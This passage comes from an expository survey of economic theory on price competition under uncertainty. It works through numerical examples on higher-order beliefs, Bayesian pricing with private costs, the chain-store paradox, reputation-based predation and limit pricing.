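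If both firms charge 4, serving the whole market would earn a firm 6, so each cuts its price slightly to make this more likely. If both charge 3, serving the whole market would lose 3.5, so each raises its price to make it less likely. At 10/3, revenue and cost from serving the whole market are both 22.2, so a firm earns the same whether it gets all the customers or none, and has no strong reason to change its price. With normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, both firms charge about 3.46, and the price approaches 10/3 as the uncertainty shrinks. The proof covers a broad class of error distributions, and Andersson and colleagues note that the selected price agrees with laboratory experiments.

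The result depends heavily on the assumption about ties. When both firms charge 10/3, they tie and earn 5.56 each, though both had given a tie zero probability. A firm that thought a tie likely, perhaps because everyone in the industry prices in whole dollars, might well stay at 4, where it would earn 7.5 by sharing the market. The test also assumes that each firm's belief is centred on the price its rival actually charges, so it can help choose among equilibria but doesn't explain how the firms came to expect one.

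### When distant beliefs matter

Firms might also know each other's costs but be unsure about something much further along the chain of beliefs, such as what firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks firm 2 knows. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that this can make a large difference. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* gives a version with numbers. Two players each decide whether to attack, and each gets 0.4 if both do. A player who attacks alone loses 0.6, and one who doesn't attack gets 0. (A price rise that is profitable only if the rival follows has the same structure.) If these payoffs are common knowledge, there is an equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does.

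Now suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and attacking in bad conditions loses money whatever the other player does. Only player 1 sees the conditions. If they are good, player 1's computer sends player 2 a message, and the two computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one goes missing. Each message has a one-half chance of going missing.

If player 2 has received no message, it believes with probability 2/3 that conditions are bad, and it does not attack. If player 1 has sent a message but received no reply, it believes with probability 2/3 that its message was lost, in which case player 2 will not attack, so player 1 does not attack either. The same argument applies after one confirmation, then after two, and so on, so the players never attack, however many confirmations they receive. If the bad conditions were replaced by conditions so good that attacking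 is always the better choice, a similar argument would make the players attack every time.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove a general version of this for games with finitely many actions. They assume that each action would be the best choice, whatever the other players do, under some conceivable payoffs. Then for every rationalizable action there are beliefs that almost match the original ones, up to any chosen order, and make that action the only rationalizable one. In Bertrand's game with prices in whole cents, every price at or above cost is rationalizable, so the right doubts about high-order beliefs, which no researcher could observe, could make any one of these prices the only rationalizable one. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* criticises the assumption about conceivable payoffs as needlessly demanding in many settings.

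Weinstein and Yildiz drop that assumption in *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games* and still get a discouraging result for quantity competition among many firms. Even if it is common knowledge that the payoffs are within a tiny distance of their true values, and the firms know the exact values to any finite order, a researcher can't rule out any output between zero and the monopoly output.

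Four firms are enough for this to happen in the quantity example. Each produces 4.8 in equilibrium. If a firm expects each of its three rivals to produce 0.01 more, it produces 0.015 less. Each step along the chain of beliefs therefore multiplies a doubt by 1.5, so a doubt of 0.01 twelve steps away changes a firm's output by about 1.3.

In the running example with differentiated products, by contrast, doubts have less effect on prices the higher their order. Weinstein and Yildiz (2002), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, consider games in which a player's best response moves by at most a fraction b of any change in what it expects the others to do, where b is less than 1. They prove that beliefs beyond order k can change the player's action by at most b^k times the largest gap between the equilibrium actions that different beliefs could lead to. In the running example b is 1/4. Suppose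 it is common knowledge that each firm's cost is between 0 and 3, so that equilibrium prices are between 4 and 6. If a firm's beliefs about costs are fixed, all its higher-order beliefs can move its price by at most 0.5. If its beliefs about the rival's beliefs are also fixed, the remaining higher-order beliefs can move its price by at most 0.125, and one order later the limit is about 0.03.

Best responses are this flat because many buyers stick with the product they prefer. If buyers switched ten times as readily, so that q1 = 12 − 11p1 + 10p2, the equilibrium price would be 1, and firm 1 would change its price by about 0.45 times any small change in firm 2's price. With identical products, a firm that wants to undercut its rival has to lower its price by as much as the rival does, so no b below 1 exists and the guarantee no longer applies.

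Weinstein and Yildiz add that where high-order beliefs have large effects, the limits of people's reasoning may matter at least as much as their incentives. This is less of a concern for the differentiated products in the running example. There, a rise of 3 in firm 2's cost moved firm 1's price by 0.4, but a mistake of 3 about what firm 2 believed moved it by only 0.1.

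## Price competition when each firm's costs are private

When firms don't know each other's costs, each needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) thought this endless series of beliefs was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with such games. He replaced the series with a single probability distribution.

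### Types and a common prior

One of Harsanyi's examples is price competition between two firms that know little about each other's costs and finances. He adds four imaginary random draws before the firms choose their prices. For each firm, one draw determines its costs and finances, and another determines how much it learns about its rival. Each firm sees only its own two draws, which make up its type. Both firms know the joint probability distribution of the four draws, which is the common prior.

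Once firm 1 knows its own type, it can use the prior to calculate the probability of each of firm 2's possible types. Firm 2's type includes what firm 2 has found out, so firm 1 also gets probabilities for firm 2's beliefs, for firm 2's beliefs about firm 1's beliefs, and so on. The new game has complete information, but it includes chance moves that each firm only partly sees. Its Nash equilibria give Bayesian equilibria of the original game. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each firm's pricing rule sets a price for each of its types and is a best response to the other firm's rule, given the probabilities of the types.

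The draws don't have to be real. Harsanyi also describes the two firms as a random selection from populations of possible firms with different costs. The prior is then what an outside observer would believe given exactly the information that the firms share.

In this construction, Harsanyi's firms don't need to know each other's costs, but the possible types, their probabilities, the demand curves and the firms' rationality are still common knowledge. Battigalli (2023) states in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* that the theory informally assumes that the whole Bayesian game is common knowledge. Harsanyi knew that firms' real beliefs might not fit any common prior, and he discussed such cases in the third part of his work.

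### The running example with private costs

Suppose each firm's cost is 0 or 4 with equal probability, independently of the other's. Firm 1's best response is still 3 + c1/2 + (expected p2)/4. Since the firms are in the same position, they have the same average price P. The average cost is 2, so P = 3 + 1 + P/4, which gives P = 5.33. A firm with a cost of 0 therefore charges 3 + 5.33/4 = 4.33, and a firm with a cost of 4 charges 6.33.

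If the firms knew each other's costs, there would be four separate games:

| Costs of firms 1 and 2 | Prices when both know both costs | Prices when costs are private |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4.33 and 4.33 |
| 0 and 4 | 4.53 and 6.13 | 4.33 and 6.33 |
| 4 and 0 | 6.13 and 4.53 | 6.33 and 4.33 |
| 4 and 4 | 6.67 and 6.67 | 6.33 and 6.33 |

The average price is 5.33 whether or not the firms know each other's costs, because best responses in this example are straight lines. Keeping costs private changes only how prices vary from case to case. When both costs are 0, each firm charges more than it would if it knew its rival's cost, because the rival might have a high cost, and each earns 33.2 instead of 32. When both costs are 4, each charges less because the rival might have a low cost, and each earns 13.2 instead of 14.2.

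A firm's type can also describe what it has learned about a rival's cost. Suppose it is common knowledge that firm 2's cost is 0, that firm 1's cost is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and that firm 2 has a 50% chance of having learned firm 1's cost. Firm 2 then has three types. It charges 4.01 if it has learned that firm 1's cost is 0, 4.52 if it has learned that the cost is 4, and 4.27 if it has learned nothing. Firm 1 doesn't know whether firm 2 is informed, and it charges 4.03 if its own cost is 0 and 6.10 if its own cost is 4.

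### Identical products

With identical products, a firm that misjudged its rival's cost could lose the whole market. Spulber (1995), in *Bertrand Competition When Rivals' Costs Are Unknown*, showed that when costs are private, a firm that raises its price slightly becomes only slightly more likely to lose the market. Each firm accepts some risk of losing in return for a margin if it wins, so it prices above cost and expects a profit.

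The simplest case has two firms whose costs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose first that demand is fixed: buyers want one unit in total, as long as the price is at most 1. If firm 2 charges (1 + c2)/2, then firm 1 undercuts it at price p whenever c2 is above 2p − 1, which has probability 2(1 − p). Firm 1's expected profit is

2(p − c1)(1 − p),

and this is highest halfway between c1 and 1, at p = (1 + c1)/2. Firm 1's best response is the same rule that firm 2 uses, so the rule is an equilibrium.

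Now let demand be 1 − p, so that a lower price also sells more units. If firm 2 charges (1 + 2c2)/3, firm 1 wins with probability 3(1 − p)/2 and sells 1 − p units when it does. Its expected profit is

(3/2)(p − c1)(1 − p)²,

which is highest at p = (1 + 2c1)/3. A firm with a cost of 0.2 charges 0.6 when demand is fixed and 0.47 when it isn't.

Höhener and Bichler (2026), in *Stability Beyond Minty*, give a formula that covers both cases. With n firms, costs uniform between 0 and 1, and demand (1 − p)^s, a firm with cost c charges

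(1 + (n − 1 + s)c)/(n + s).

If there are ten firms and demand is 1 − p, a firm with zero cost charges about 0.09. Prices differ across firms in this model, even though no firm randomises, because each firm's price depends on its own cost.

### Whether cost uncertainty softens competition

Spulber wrote that, with the number of firms fixed, "asymmetric information appears to reduce competition", and several later authors said much the same. Lagerlöf (2016), in *Bertrand under Uncertainty*, points out that prices above cost don't establish this. In the textbook Bertrand model, firms' costs are known and equal, whereas Spulber's firms don't know their rivals' costs and usually have different ones. The difference in costs alone is enough to give the lower-cost firm a profit. Isolating the effect of secrecy requires comparing Spulber's firms with firms whose costs differ in the same way but are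 common knowledge.

When costs are known, the lower-cost firm serves the whole market at a price equal to its rival's cost, or at its own monopoly price if that is lower. With demand 1 − p, the monopoly price for a firm with cost c is (1 + c)/2. If the costs are 0.2 and 0.3, the price is 0.3 when both are known and 0.47 when they are private. If the costs are 0.2 and 0.8, the known-cost price is 0.6, while the private-cost price is still 0.47. Secrecy therefore raises the price when costs are close together and lowers it when they are far apart.

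The lower of the two costs is 1/3 on average, so the expected market price with private costs is (1 + 2/3)/3 = 5/9, or about 0.556. With known costs, if the lower cost is c, the other is equally likely to be anywhere between c and 1, and the cheaper firm's monopoly price is the midpoint of that range. Half the time the rival's cost is above the monopoly price, and the cheaper firm charges the monopoly price. The other half, it charges its rival's cost. Its average price is (3 + 5c)/8, and averaging over c gives 7/12, or about 0.583. In this example, uncertainty about costs makes competition slightly tougher, lowering the average price. It also raises both the firms' expected profits and the buyers' expected surplus by about 7%, because the price depends on the winner's cost instead of the loser's, so buyers purchase more when the goods are cheap to make.

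Hansen (1988), in *Auctions with Endogenous Quantity*, had already proved a result of this kind seven years before Spulber's article. He studied two sellers who bid for the right to serve a market in which buyers purchase more at a lower price. In an open auction, the sellers undercut each other publicly until one drops out, so the price falls to the second-lowest cost, as it does when costs are known. In a sealed-bid auction, each seller names one price without seeing the other's, which is Spulber's game. As Lagerlöf sets it out, Hansen's argument that sealed bids lead to a lower expected price has three steps, and the uniform example supplies the numbers:

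1. In the open auction the price is the second-lowest cost, whether or not demand depends on price. This averages 2/3.
2. When demand is fixed, open and sealed auctions have the same expected price. This is the revenue equivalence theorem of auction theory, and the example agrees with it: the sealed-bid price is (1 + c)/2, which averages 2/3 when the winner's cost averages 1/3.
3. When demand depends on price, sellers in the sealed auction bid lower, because a high price now loses sales even if it wins. The average falls from 2/3 to 5/9.

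Hansen assumed that the cheaper seller's monopoly price is always above the other's cost. Without this assumption, step 1 fails because the cheaper seller sometimes prefers a price below the second-lowest cost. This lowers the known-cost average in the example from 2/3 to 7/12, which is still above the private-cost average of 5/9. Lagerlöf proves that with demand 1 − p and independent costs, the conclusion holds for any number of firms and for a family of cost distributions.

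In the open auction, a seller can keep undercutting as long as the price is above its own cost, without knowing the other seller's cost or how likely each possible cost is. The price that follows in theory from common knowledge of costs can therefore come about without that knowledge, if sellers can see and answer each other's bids. Hansen suggested auction models as an alternative to price-setting models partly because the latter "impose strong information requirements on agents", although his sealed bidders still need to know the cost distribution.

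### Costs that rise and fall together

Hansen and Spulber both assumed that firms' costs are independent. Lagerlöf considers this restrictive, because changes in wages, interest rates and energy prices affect all the firms in a market. In the extreme case, every firm has the same cost. If they all know that cost, Bertrand's result holds and no firm makes a profit, but if each has only an imprecise idea of it, they may well keep their prices higher.

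In Lagerlöf's two-firm model, each firm sees a private signal between 0 and 1. A firm's cost is (1 − a) times its own signal plus a times its rival's. If a is 0, the costs are independent, as in Spulber's model. If a is 1/2, both firms' costs equal the average of the two signals, which neither firm knows exactly.

Suppose a = 1/2 and both signals are uniform. If the signals are common knowledge, the price equals the shared cost, which averages 1/2. If they are private and demand is fixed, a firm with signal s charges (1 + s)/2, and the market price averages 2/3. If they are private and demand is 1 − p, the firm charges 5/12 + 7s/12, and the market price averages 0.61. So uncertainty softens competition in both cases, as Spulber said.

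The correlation needed for secrecy to raise the expected price depends on demand. If demand is fixed, any positive correlation is enough. With demand 1 − p, a has to be above about 0.215, which means a correlation between the two costs of about 0.51. The more strongly buyers respond to the price, the closer the threshold gets to perfect correlation. In Hansen's terms, revenue equivalence no longer holds when costs are partly shared. Sealed bids are then higher than open ones on average, and this can outweigh the pressure to bid low that arises when demand depends on price.

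Two petrol stations that buy from the same wholesaler might be close to Lagerlöf's case, while two builders who use different methods might be closer to Hansen's. To tell whether secrecy raises prices in a market, an economist therefore needs to estimate how closely the firms' costs move together and how much buyers respond to price.

Shared costs can also lead to the "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction loses money because everyone else had reason to bid less aggressively. Suppose demand is 1 − p, a is 1/2 and the signals are 0.1 and 0.9. Both firms' cost is then 0.5, but the firm with the lower signal charges 0.475 and loses money on every unit. With this demand and this value of a, the winner makes a loss one time in six. Lagerlöf calls this a weak version of the curse because the firm hasn't made a mistake. It set its price knowing that if it won, its rival must have had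 a higher signal, and it still expected a profit on average. For other demand curves and signal distributions, the probability of a loss can be arbitrarily close to one.

### Sharing cost information

Firms could remove the uncertainty by telling each other their costs. In 1986, Esther Gal-Or studied two firms that sell differentiated products, have independent costs, and decide before learning their costs whether to share them. She found that secrecy is a dominant strategy, meaning that a firm does better by keeping its costs secret whatever the other firm does.

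The running example, again with costs of 0 or 4, is consistent with her result. If neither firm shares its cost, each expects to earn 24.22. A firm that shares alone expects to earn 23.96. If firm 2 shares, firm 1 expects to earn 24.11 by sharing too and 24.36 by not sharing. Sharing lowers firm 1's expected profit by about 0.26 either way, because firm 2 lowers its price when it learns that firm 1's cost is low and raises it when it learns that the cost is high. Firm 2's average price doesn't change, but firm 1 now faces a low-priced rival when it has the most to gain from each sale.

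In 1996 Michael Raith extended the analysis to any number of firms and to correlated costs, and reported that Gal-Or's result could be reversed. Jin showed in 2000 that this reversal came from an algebraic error and that Gal-Or's result also holds in Raith's setting. According to Lagerlöf's account of this history, Xavier Vives's 1999 survey of the field had repeated Raith's incorrect result.

These models assume that a firm that decides to share its cost tells the truth. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) drops this assumption. Its firms already know their own costs and can claim anything about them. In the running example, suppose firm 2 believes what firm 1 says. If firm 1 has a cost of 0 but claims a cost of 4, firm 2 charges about 0.53 more, and firm 1's expected profit rises from 36.4 to 38.7. Firm 1 would make the same claim if its cost were 4, so firm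 2 learns nothing from it.

Dai and Merotto ask whether a mediator could help. Each firm privately reports its cost to the mediator, who then recommends a price to each firm and may reveal some reports only indirectly or at random. They prove that with linear demand and independent private costs, the mediator cannot change the outcome, whatever the distribution of costs. Higher-cost firms want to charge more, so any recommendations the firms are willing to follow must pair a high reported cost with high rival prices. But low-cost firms have larger margins and therefore benefit most from high rival prices, so they would report high costs too.

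The result is different if firms have private information about demand. A firm with many customers wants to charge more and also gains more from high rival prices, so the two motives no longer conflict. But the mediator can help only if demand might be very low. Suppose both costs in the running example are zero and the 12 in each demand curve becomes a private number that averages 12. The lowest possible value must then be below 2.4, according to Dai and Merotto's formula. A firm with demand that low gains little from high rival prices, so it will report truthfully in return for information about its rival.

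Dai and Merotto were partly motivated by pricing software such as RealPage's, which combined non-public data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Their impossibility result applies to information that the mediator can't check. Software that reads costs directly from a firm's accounts doesn't need the firm to report them honestly, so the result doesn't show that such software is harmless.

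### An unknown number of rivals

A firm may also be unsure whether it has a rival. Janssen and Rasmusen (1998), in *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a carpenter quoting a price to a homeowner who has probably, but not certainly, asked other carpenters too. In their model, all firms have the same cost, and each is active with a known probability.

Suppose there are two carpenters with zero costs, each is active with probability 0.8, and the homeowner will pay up to 10. A carpenter who charges 10 gets the job only if the other is inactive, and so expects to earn 2. In equilibrium, the carpenters randomise as the firms did in Levitan and Shubik's model, here over prices between 2 and 10, all of which must earn 2 on average. If F(p) is the probability that an active rival charges less than p, then

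p × (1 − 0.8F(p)) = 2,

so F(p) = (1 − 2/p)/0.8. Half of the prices are below 3.33.

With two potential carpenters, the homeowner pays 3.33 on average when at least one is active. The average falls to 0.97 with three potential carpenters and 0.26 with four. In the standard Bertrand model, the price drops from 10 to zero as soon as there is a second firm. The more gradual decline in Janssen and Rasmusen's model resembles the pattern that Bresnahan and Reiss found in 1991 when they studied how profits depend on the number of firms in a market.

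The carpenters profit because a rival may be absent. If each could see whether the other was active, a lone carpenter would charge 10 and two would charge zero, and the average price when at least one is active would still be 3.33. Their uncertainty only spreads the profit over more jobs, at least when demand is fixed and they don't mind risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Rasmusen (1996) considers sellers who do care about risk. A high price is a gamble that nobody else is bidding, so cautious sellers charge less, but a firm close to bankruptcy may charge more because its creditors bear part of any loss.

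### Whether an equilibrium exists and how to compute it

The formulas for Spulber's model depend on convenient distributions and on firms that are alike. In other cases it isn't obvious that an equilibrium exists, because a firm's sales jump when it undercuts its rival, and the usual existence proofs require profits to change smoothly. There may also be implausible equilibria. For example, a firm with a high cost could charge less than its cost because it is sure that a cheaper rival will undercut it. The rival then has to charge even less, and neither can gain by changing its price. But the high-cost firm gains nothing by pricing below cost, and it would lose money if the rival ever failed to undercut it.

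*Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) proves that a class of Bertrand games with private information has equilibria without this defect. In these equilibria, each firm's price never falls as its type rises, and the pricing rules remain sensible when rivals occasionally make small mistakes. The proof allows for "affiliated" types, which roughly means that a high cost for one firm makes high costs for the others more likely. It doesn't provide a formula for the prices.

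Economists who need numerical solutions often use learning algorithms, which start with a pricing rule and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises profit. The standard guarantee that this process will reach the equilibrium is the Minty condition, which roughly requires that the adjustments never point away from the equilibrium. Höhener and Bichler prove that the condition fails in Spulber's type of game, even for pricing rules arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. They therefore searched 243 versions of the problem for another guarantee, a quantity that keeps falling until the process reaches equilibrium. The versions differed in the number of firms, the demand curve, the cost distribution and the method of adjustment. Their solver found a candidate in every version, although in six of them the rate at which the quantity falls rounded to zero. All the firms in these calculations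 share one pricing rule, so the results are about computing an equilibrium and don't show that firms learning separately would reach it.

Höhener and Bichler take the cost distribution as given, as Harsanyi and Spulber did. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026), firms instead start without knowing the distribution and learn about it over repeated rounds. In numerical tests, their pricing rules approach those of firms that knew the distribution from the start.

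## Entry and predatory pricing when the incumbent's costs or motives are hidden

Firms that set their prices once and at the same time can't learn from each other's prices in time to act on them. But when one firm, the incumbent, is already in the market, others can see what it charges before deciding whether to enter. The incumbent might then cut its price to drive out a newcomer or discourage the next one, which economists call predatory pricing.

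Many economists have argued that no rational firm would use predatory pricing. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, summarise this argument and associate it mainly with the economist McGee. A price war costs the predator money, and a rival that understands the war is temporary can wait for it to end. Even if the rival leaves, new ones may arrive as soon as the price rises again.

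### The chain-store game

Reinhard Selten modeled the question as a game in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, each with one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to open a shop, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain can either share that town's market peacefully or fight with aggressive prices.

| What happens in a town | Entrant earns | Chain earns |
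|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| The entrant comes in and the chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

An entrant that stays out earns 1 by using its money elsewhere. The chain wants the highest total over all 20 towns. It seems obvious that the chain should fight early, since a fight costs it 2 and each later entrant it scares off is worth 3.

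But suppose the payoffs and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. In town 20 the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it will share, and entrant 20 will come in whatever happened in the earlier towns. A fight in town 19 therefore can't keep entrant 20 out, so the chain will share there too, and entrant 19 will come in. The same reasoning applies all the way back to town 1. All 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40.

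Even if the chain had fought every entrant so far, the next one would still expect it to share the market. Milgrom and Roberts attribute this odd expectation to common knowledge. Entrant 20 only has to know that the chain will do whatever is most profitable. In town 19, the chain has to know that entrant 20 knows this, and entrant 19 has to know that the chain knows it. By town 1, the argument relies on nearly forty nested levels of such knowledge.

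Selten didn't believe the result himself. Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote him as saying that in the chain's position he "would follow deterrence theory". In his experience, mathematically trained people accepted the logic of the induction but rejected it "as a guide to practical behavior". In *The Chain Store Paradox*, the paper in which he described the game, he cautioned against reading the story as a model of a real market. He concluded that explaining what people do in such games requires a theory of limited rationality. Other economists kept the players rational and changed the assumptions about what they know.

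### A small chance that the chain likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, assume that the entrants are slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. With a small probability, the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight an entrant than share the market even if there were only one town, perhaps because its costs are low or its owner enjoys being tough. Otherwise it is "weak" and has Selten's payoffs. Only the chain knows its type, but the probability is common knowledge, as in Harsanyi's games.

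An entrant earns 2 if it comes in and the chain doesn't fight, 0 if the chain fights, and 1 if it stays out, so it should come in only if the chance of a fight is below one half. A strong chain always fights. By Bayes' rule, if an entrant comes in at those odds and the chain fights, the probability that the chain is strong at least doubles. If that probability starts at 0.001, it can't double ten times without passing 1, so only a few entrants can have a reason to test the chain.

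Kreps and Wilson's exact rule, applied to Selten's payoffs, is that an entrant stays out while the probability that the chain is strong exceeds (1/2)^n, where n is the number of towns left, including the entrant's own. If the probability is 0.001, it exceeds (1/2)^10, which is about 0.00098, but not (1/2)^9, which is about 0.00195. The first 11 of the 20 entrants have at least ten towns left, so they all stay out.

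If an entrant came into town 1 anyway, even a weak chain would fight. Sharing would save it 2 but reveal that it is weak, and it would then lose 3 in each of towns 2 to 11. Entrant 12 comes in because a weak chain now fights with probability only about 0.26. If the chain shares, everyone knows it is weak, and all the remaining competitors enter. If it fights, the probability that it is strong rises to 1/256, which leaves entrant 13 indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrant 13 then stays out with probability 2/3, so fighting entrant 12 costs a weak chain 2 and gives it a 2/3 chance of gaining 3. The expected gain equals the cost, so the weak chain is also willing to randomise.

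A weak chain expects to earn 73 in this equilibrium, compared with 40 when everyone knows it is weak. The result depends little on the size of the doubt, since halving the probability brings in only about one more entrant. A one-in-a-million chance would deter only the first of 20 entrants, but the first 81 of 100.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that the chain can deter entry even if every entrant knows it is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The chain may then fight an entrant to appear strong to the others, and an entrant that foresees this stays out.

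In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the entrants have a different doubt about the incumbent. It always loses by fighting in any single market, as McGee argued, but the entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting, and another small chance that it always shares. The incumbent's cost of fighting and the entrants' alternatives also vary, and each firm knows only its own. No firm has to randomise in this version. Some entrants may have such poor alternatives that they enter even though they expect a fight, so an occasional price war can interrupt the incumbent's long run of monopoly profits.

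Longer price wars are possible if the entrant also has a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single entrant has many opportunities to enter, and it may be tough enough to prefer being in the market even during a price war. A weak firm on either side may keep fighting in the hope that the other gives in first. With Selten's payoffs and continuous time, if each firm sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other is tough, a weak entrant gives up immediately about nine times in ten. If the chance that the entrant is tough is instead 10%, a weak chain gives up immediately about 97% of the time.

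### Rosenthal's probabilities on later moves

A year earlier, Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had proposed that each player assign subjective probabilities to everybody's later moves and work backwards. He described a choice between a sure sum and a gamble on a sensible stranger. The gamble pays 1 million if the stranger picks an option that earns the stranger one dollar, and nothing if the stranger picks the option that earns nothing. Most people would accept a sure sum somewhat below 1 million. Rosenthal concluded that when the stakes are high, people don't completely rely on others to be rational. A player might make a mistake, not bother to analyse the whole game, or have a different idea of what is rational.

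Rosenthal's main example is a game, now usually called the centipede, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Both do well if the game lasts a long time, but each would rather stop than have the other stop at the next move. Under standard backward induction, the first player stops at once. Rosenthal instead assumes that a player makes the better of two moves with probability 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in payoff between the two moves.

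1. At the last move, player 2 gets 11 by stopping and 10 by continuing. D is 1, so player 2 stops with probability 0.9.
2. One move earlier, player 1 gets 8 by stopping. Continuing brings 7 if player 2 then stops and 10 if not, which averages 7.3. D is 0.7, so player 1 stops with probability 0.78.
3. One move before that, player 2 gets 9 by stopping. Continuing brings 8 with probability 0.78 and otherwise 11, which averages 8.66. D is 0.34, and the probability of stopping falls to about 0.64.

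The doubts build up in this way until, some moves after the start, the players are certain to continue. So a 10% doubt about the last move can reverse the prediction for the early ones. But Rosenthal still assumes it is common knowledge that both players use the same formula. He concedes that this is hard to believe and says that the players could use different formulas, as long as the general form of their views, with probabilities that depend strongly enough on payoff differences, is common knowledge.

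He then argues that the same thing happens in the chain-store game, though he leaves out the calculation. This step needs the further assumption that the entrants' probabilities respond to past fights as well as to payoffs. In the centipede, a doubt about the last move directly changes what the previous player can expect from continuing. In the chain-store game, the chain's payoffs just add up across towns, so a fight in town 19 gains the chain nothing unless it makes entrant 20 more afraid.

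If they do, the chain's decision is fairly simple. Suppose it thinks that fighting now would raise the chance of each later entrant staying out by q, and that it would share the market with any that entered. With m towns still to come, the fight costs 2 and raises expected later profits by 3qm. Fighting is therefore profitable in town 1 if q is above 3.5 percentage points, but in town 19 only if q is above 67 percentage points. The chain needs an estimate of q to make this calculation, but it doesn't need to know what the entrants believe about its payoffs or about each other.

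### Choosing between the repairs

Both approaches make it reasonable for the chain to fight early and share late, as Selten would have done, but each depends on a different unexplained assumption. Kreps and Wilson note that the weakness of Rosenthal's approach, as he admitted, is its ad hoc assessment of how entrants will behave. They concede that their own assumptions about the entrants' information are also ad hoc, and that small changes in them greatly affect the outcome. They suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt, and they write that "nothing in the theory of games" would help to choose it.

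This makes it very hard to predict how many competitors will enter. The figure of 11 comes from a probability of 0.001 that nobody could measure, and a probability of 0.05 would have deterred 16. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, points out that both reputation models also require the entrants to agree on what the alternative game might be, how likely it is, and how to revise that probability after a fight.

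Trockel also proposes a solution that keeps complete information. In his version, the chain decides how it will respond in each town before it knows whether the competitor will enter, and the competitor can't see this decision. A competitor can then doubt that the chain will share without doubting that it is rational. If seven fights kept the next nine competitors out, the chain would earn 45 from those nine towns, more than the 40 it gets by sharing in all 20. Trockel argues that this order of decisions is harmless, because the chain's choice matters only if the competitor enters. But in Selten's story the chain chooses after the competitor has entered, and its threat is empty because it can reconsider at that point.

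For a chain deciding whether to fight, Rosenthal's question about how later entrants will react is the more useful one, since the chain already knows its own type. Kreps and Wilson's model does better at explaining why those entrants might rationally be afraid. (Whether firms should generally replace equilibrium with their own probabilities is a wider dispute.)

### A low price as a sign of low costs

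An incumbent facing only one possible entrant has no later entrants to deter, but it may still have a reason to charge less than the monopoly price before entry, a practice called limit pricing. Bagwell and Wolinsky explain that the early theory assumed the incumbent would keep its low price after entry, which seems implausible. A rational entrant with complete information ignores the earlier price and considers only the competition it would face after entering. The incumbent then has no incentive to cut its price, as Roberts and Milgrom (1982) point out in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*.

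In Roberts and Milgrom's explanation, the incumbent has private information, such as its own cost. A low price can signal low cost because a low-cost firm loses less by charging it.

Bagwell and Wolinsky set out a version with two possible costs. To illustrate it, suppose that demand is 24 − 2p and the incumbent's unit cost is either 0 or 4, so its monopoly price is either 6 or 8. The entrant's unit cost is 2, and entry would cost it 10. After entry, the products are identical and both firms know each other's costs, so the firm with the lower cost serves the whole market at a price equal to the other's cost. The entrant would gain 22 if the incumbent's cost were 4 and lose 10 if it were 0, so it wants to enter only if the incumbent's cost is 4.

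If the low-cost incumbent charged its usual 6, a high-cost incumbent could copy it, earning 24 now and, with the entrant fooled, another 32 later as a monopolist. If the high-cost incumbent charged its own monopoly price of 8 instead, it would earn 32 now and nothing after entry. To avoid being copied, the low-cost incumbent has to lower its price to 4. A high-cost firm that copied this price would earn nothing now and 32 later, no more than it would earn by charging 8. The lower price reduces the low-cost incumbent's current profit from 72 to 64 but keeps the entrant out. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types charge different prices.

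There can also be a pooling equilibrium, in which both types of incumbent charge the same price and the entrant learns nothing from it. The entrant must believe there is at least a 22/32 (about 69%) chance that the incumbent has low costs, or it would enter. Any common price from 4 to 6 is possible, and both types prefer 6.

| | Incumbent's cost is 0 | Incumbent's cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is known | Charges 6; no entry; price stays at 6 | Charges 8; entry; price falls to 4 |
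| Separating equilibrium | Charges 4; no entry; price rises to 6 | Charges 8; entry; price falls to 4 |
| Pooling equilibrium at 6 | Charges 6; no entry; price stays at 6 | Charges 6; no entry; price rises to 8 |

In the separating equilibrium, the low price keeps out only an entrant that would have stayed out even if it had known the incumbent's cost. Buyers pay less at first and lose nothing later. In the pooling equilibrium, a high-cost incumbent keeps out an entrant that would have brought the price down to 4. Buyers save 2 per unit at first but later pay 8 per unit instead of 4.

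The low-cost incumbent doesn't always have to cut its price to prove that its cost is low. If the high cost were 7 instead of 4, the usual price of 6 would be proof enough, because a high-cost firm would lose too much by matching it. Signaling can also raise the price. Bagwell and Wolinsky cite a 1986 result by Harrington, who found that a high-cost incumbent charges more than its monopoly price if the entrant's cost tends to be high when the incumbent's is. The high price gives the entrant reason to fear that its own costs will be high too.

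### What a court would have to look for

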